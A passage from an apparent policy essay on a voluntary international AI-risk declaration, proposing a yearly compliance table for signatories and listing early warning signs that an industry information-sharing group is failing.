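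The signatories argue that no state, company or international organisation can manage these risks alone. Governments can also agree on a voluntary text much faster than on a treaty, and turn parts of it into law later. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). That would give governments an obvious occasion to ask what the signatories had done.

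Martin-Bariteau is probably right about follow-up, and it would be much easier to arrange than sanctions. One of the four civil society signatories could publish a yearly table showing which promises each signatory had kept. Companies that care enough about their reputation to sign a declaration might also care about a blank space beside their name. The table would not cover companies that never signed, so only governments could deal with them.

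### Early signs that a group is failing

Members and funders usually have to decide whether to stay long before there are any outcome data. Several warning signs appear earlier:

- Contributions fall while membership grows. Companies seldom bother to resign, so a group should count the people who filed a report or edited a draft in the past three months. A fall can be harmless if a large project has just ended.
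- A few members supply most of the reports. The group can leave out its largest contributor and count again. In the invented group of 40 companies, 120 reports would shrink to 36, and the loss of one member could do to it what the loss of one agency apparently did to the government's indicator programme.
- Alerts arrive late. The group can compare the date of each alert with the first public mention of the same attack. If most of its alerts come afterwards, members could get the same information from the news.
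- The guidance only restates what members sell. A simple test is whether a customer could follow it using a competitor's product, or with no new product at all. It is a good sign when a group recommends something that none of its sponsors sells, or criticises a sponsor's default settings.
- Companies send different people. When engineers stop coming to meetings and public affairs staff take their places, the companies probably no longer expect to learn anything there.
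- The group stops publishing a figure that it used to publish. It may have found a better measure, but then it should be willing to show both for a year.

One of these signs alone proves little, and a new group may show several in its first months. If they persist for a year, members should consider merging the group with another or closing it, because a failing group takes up the time of some of the few people who understand agents.
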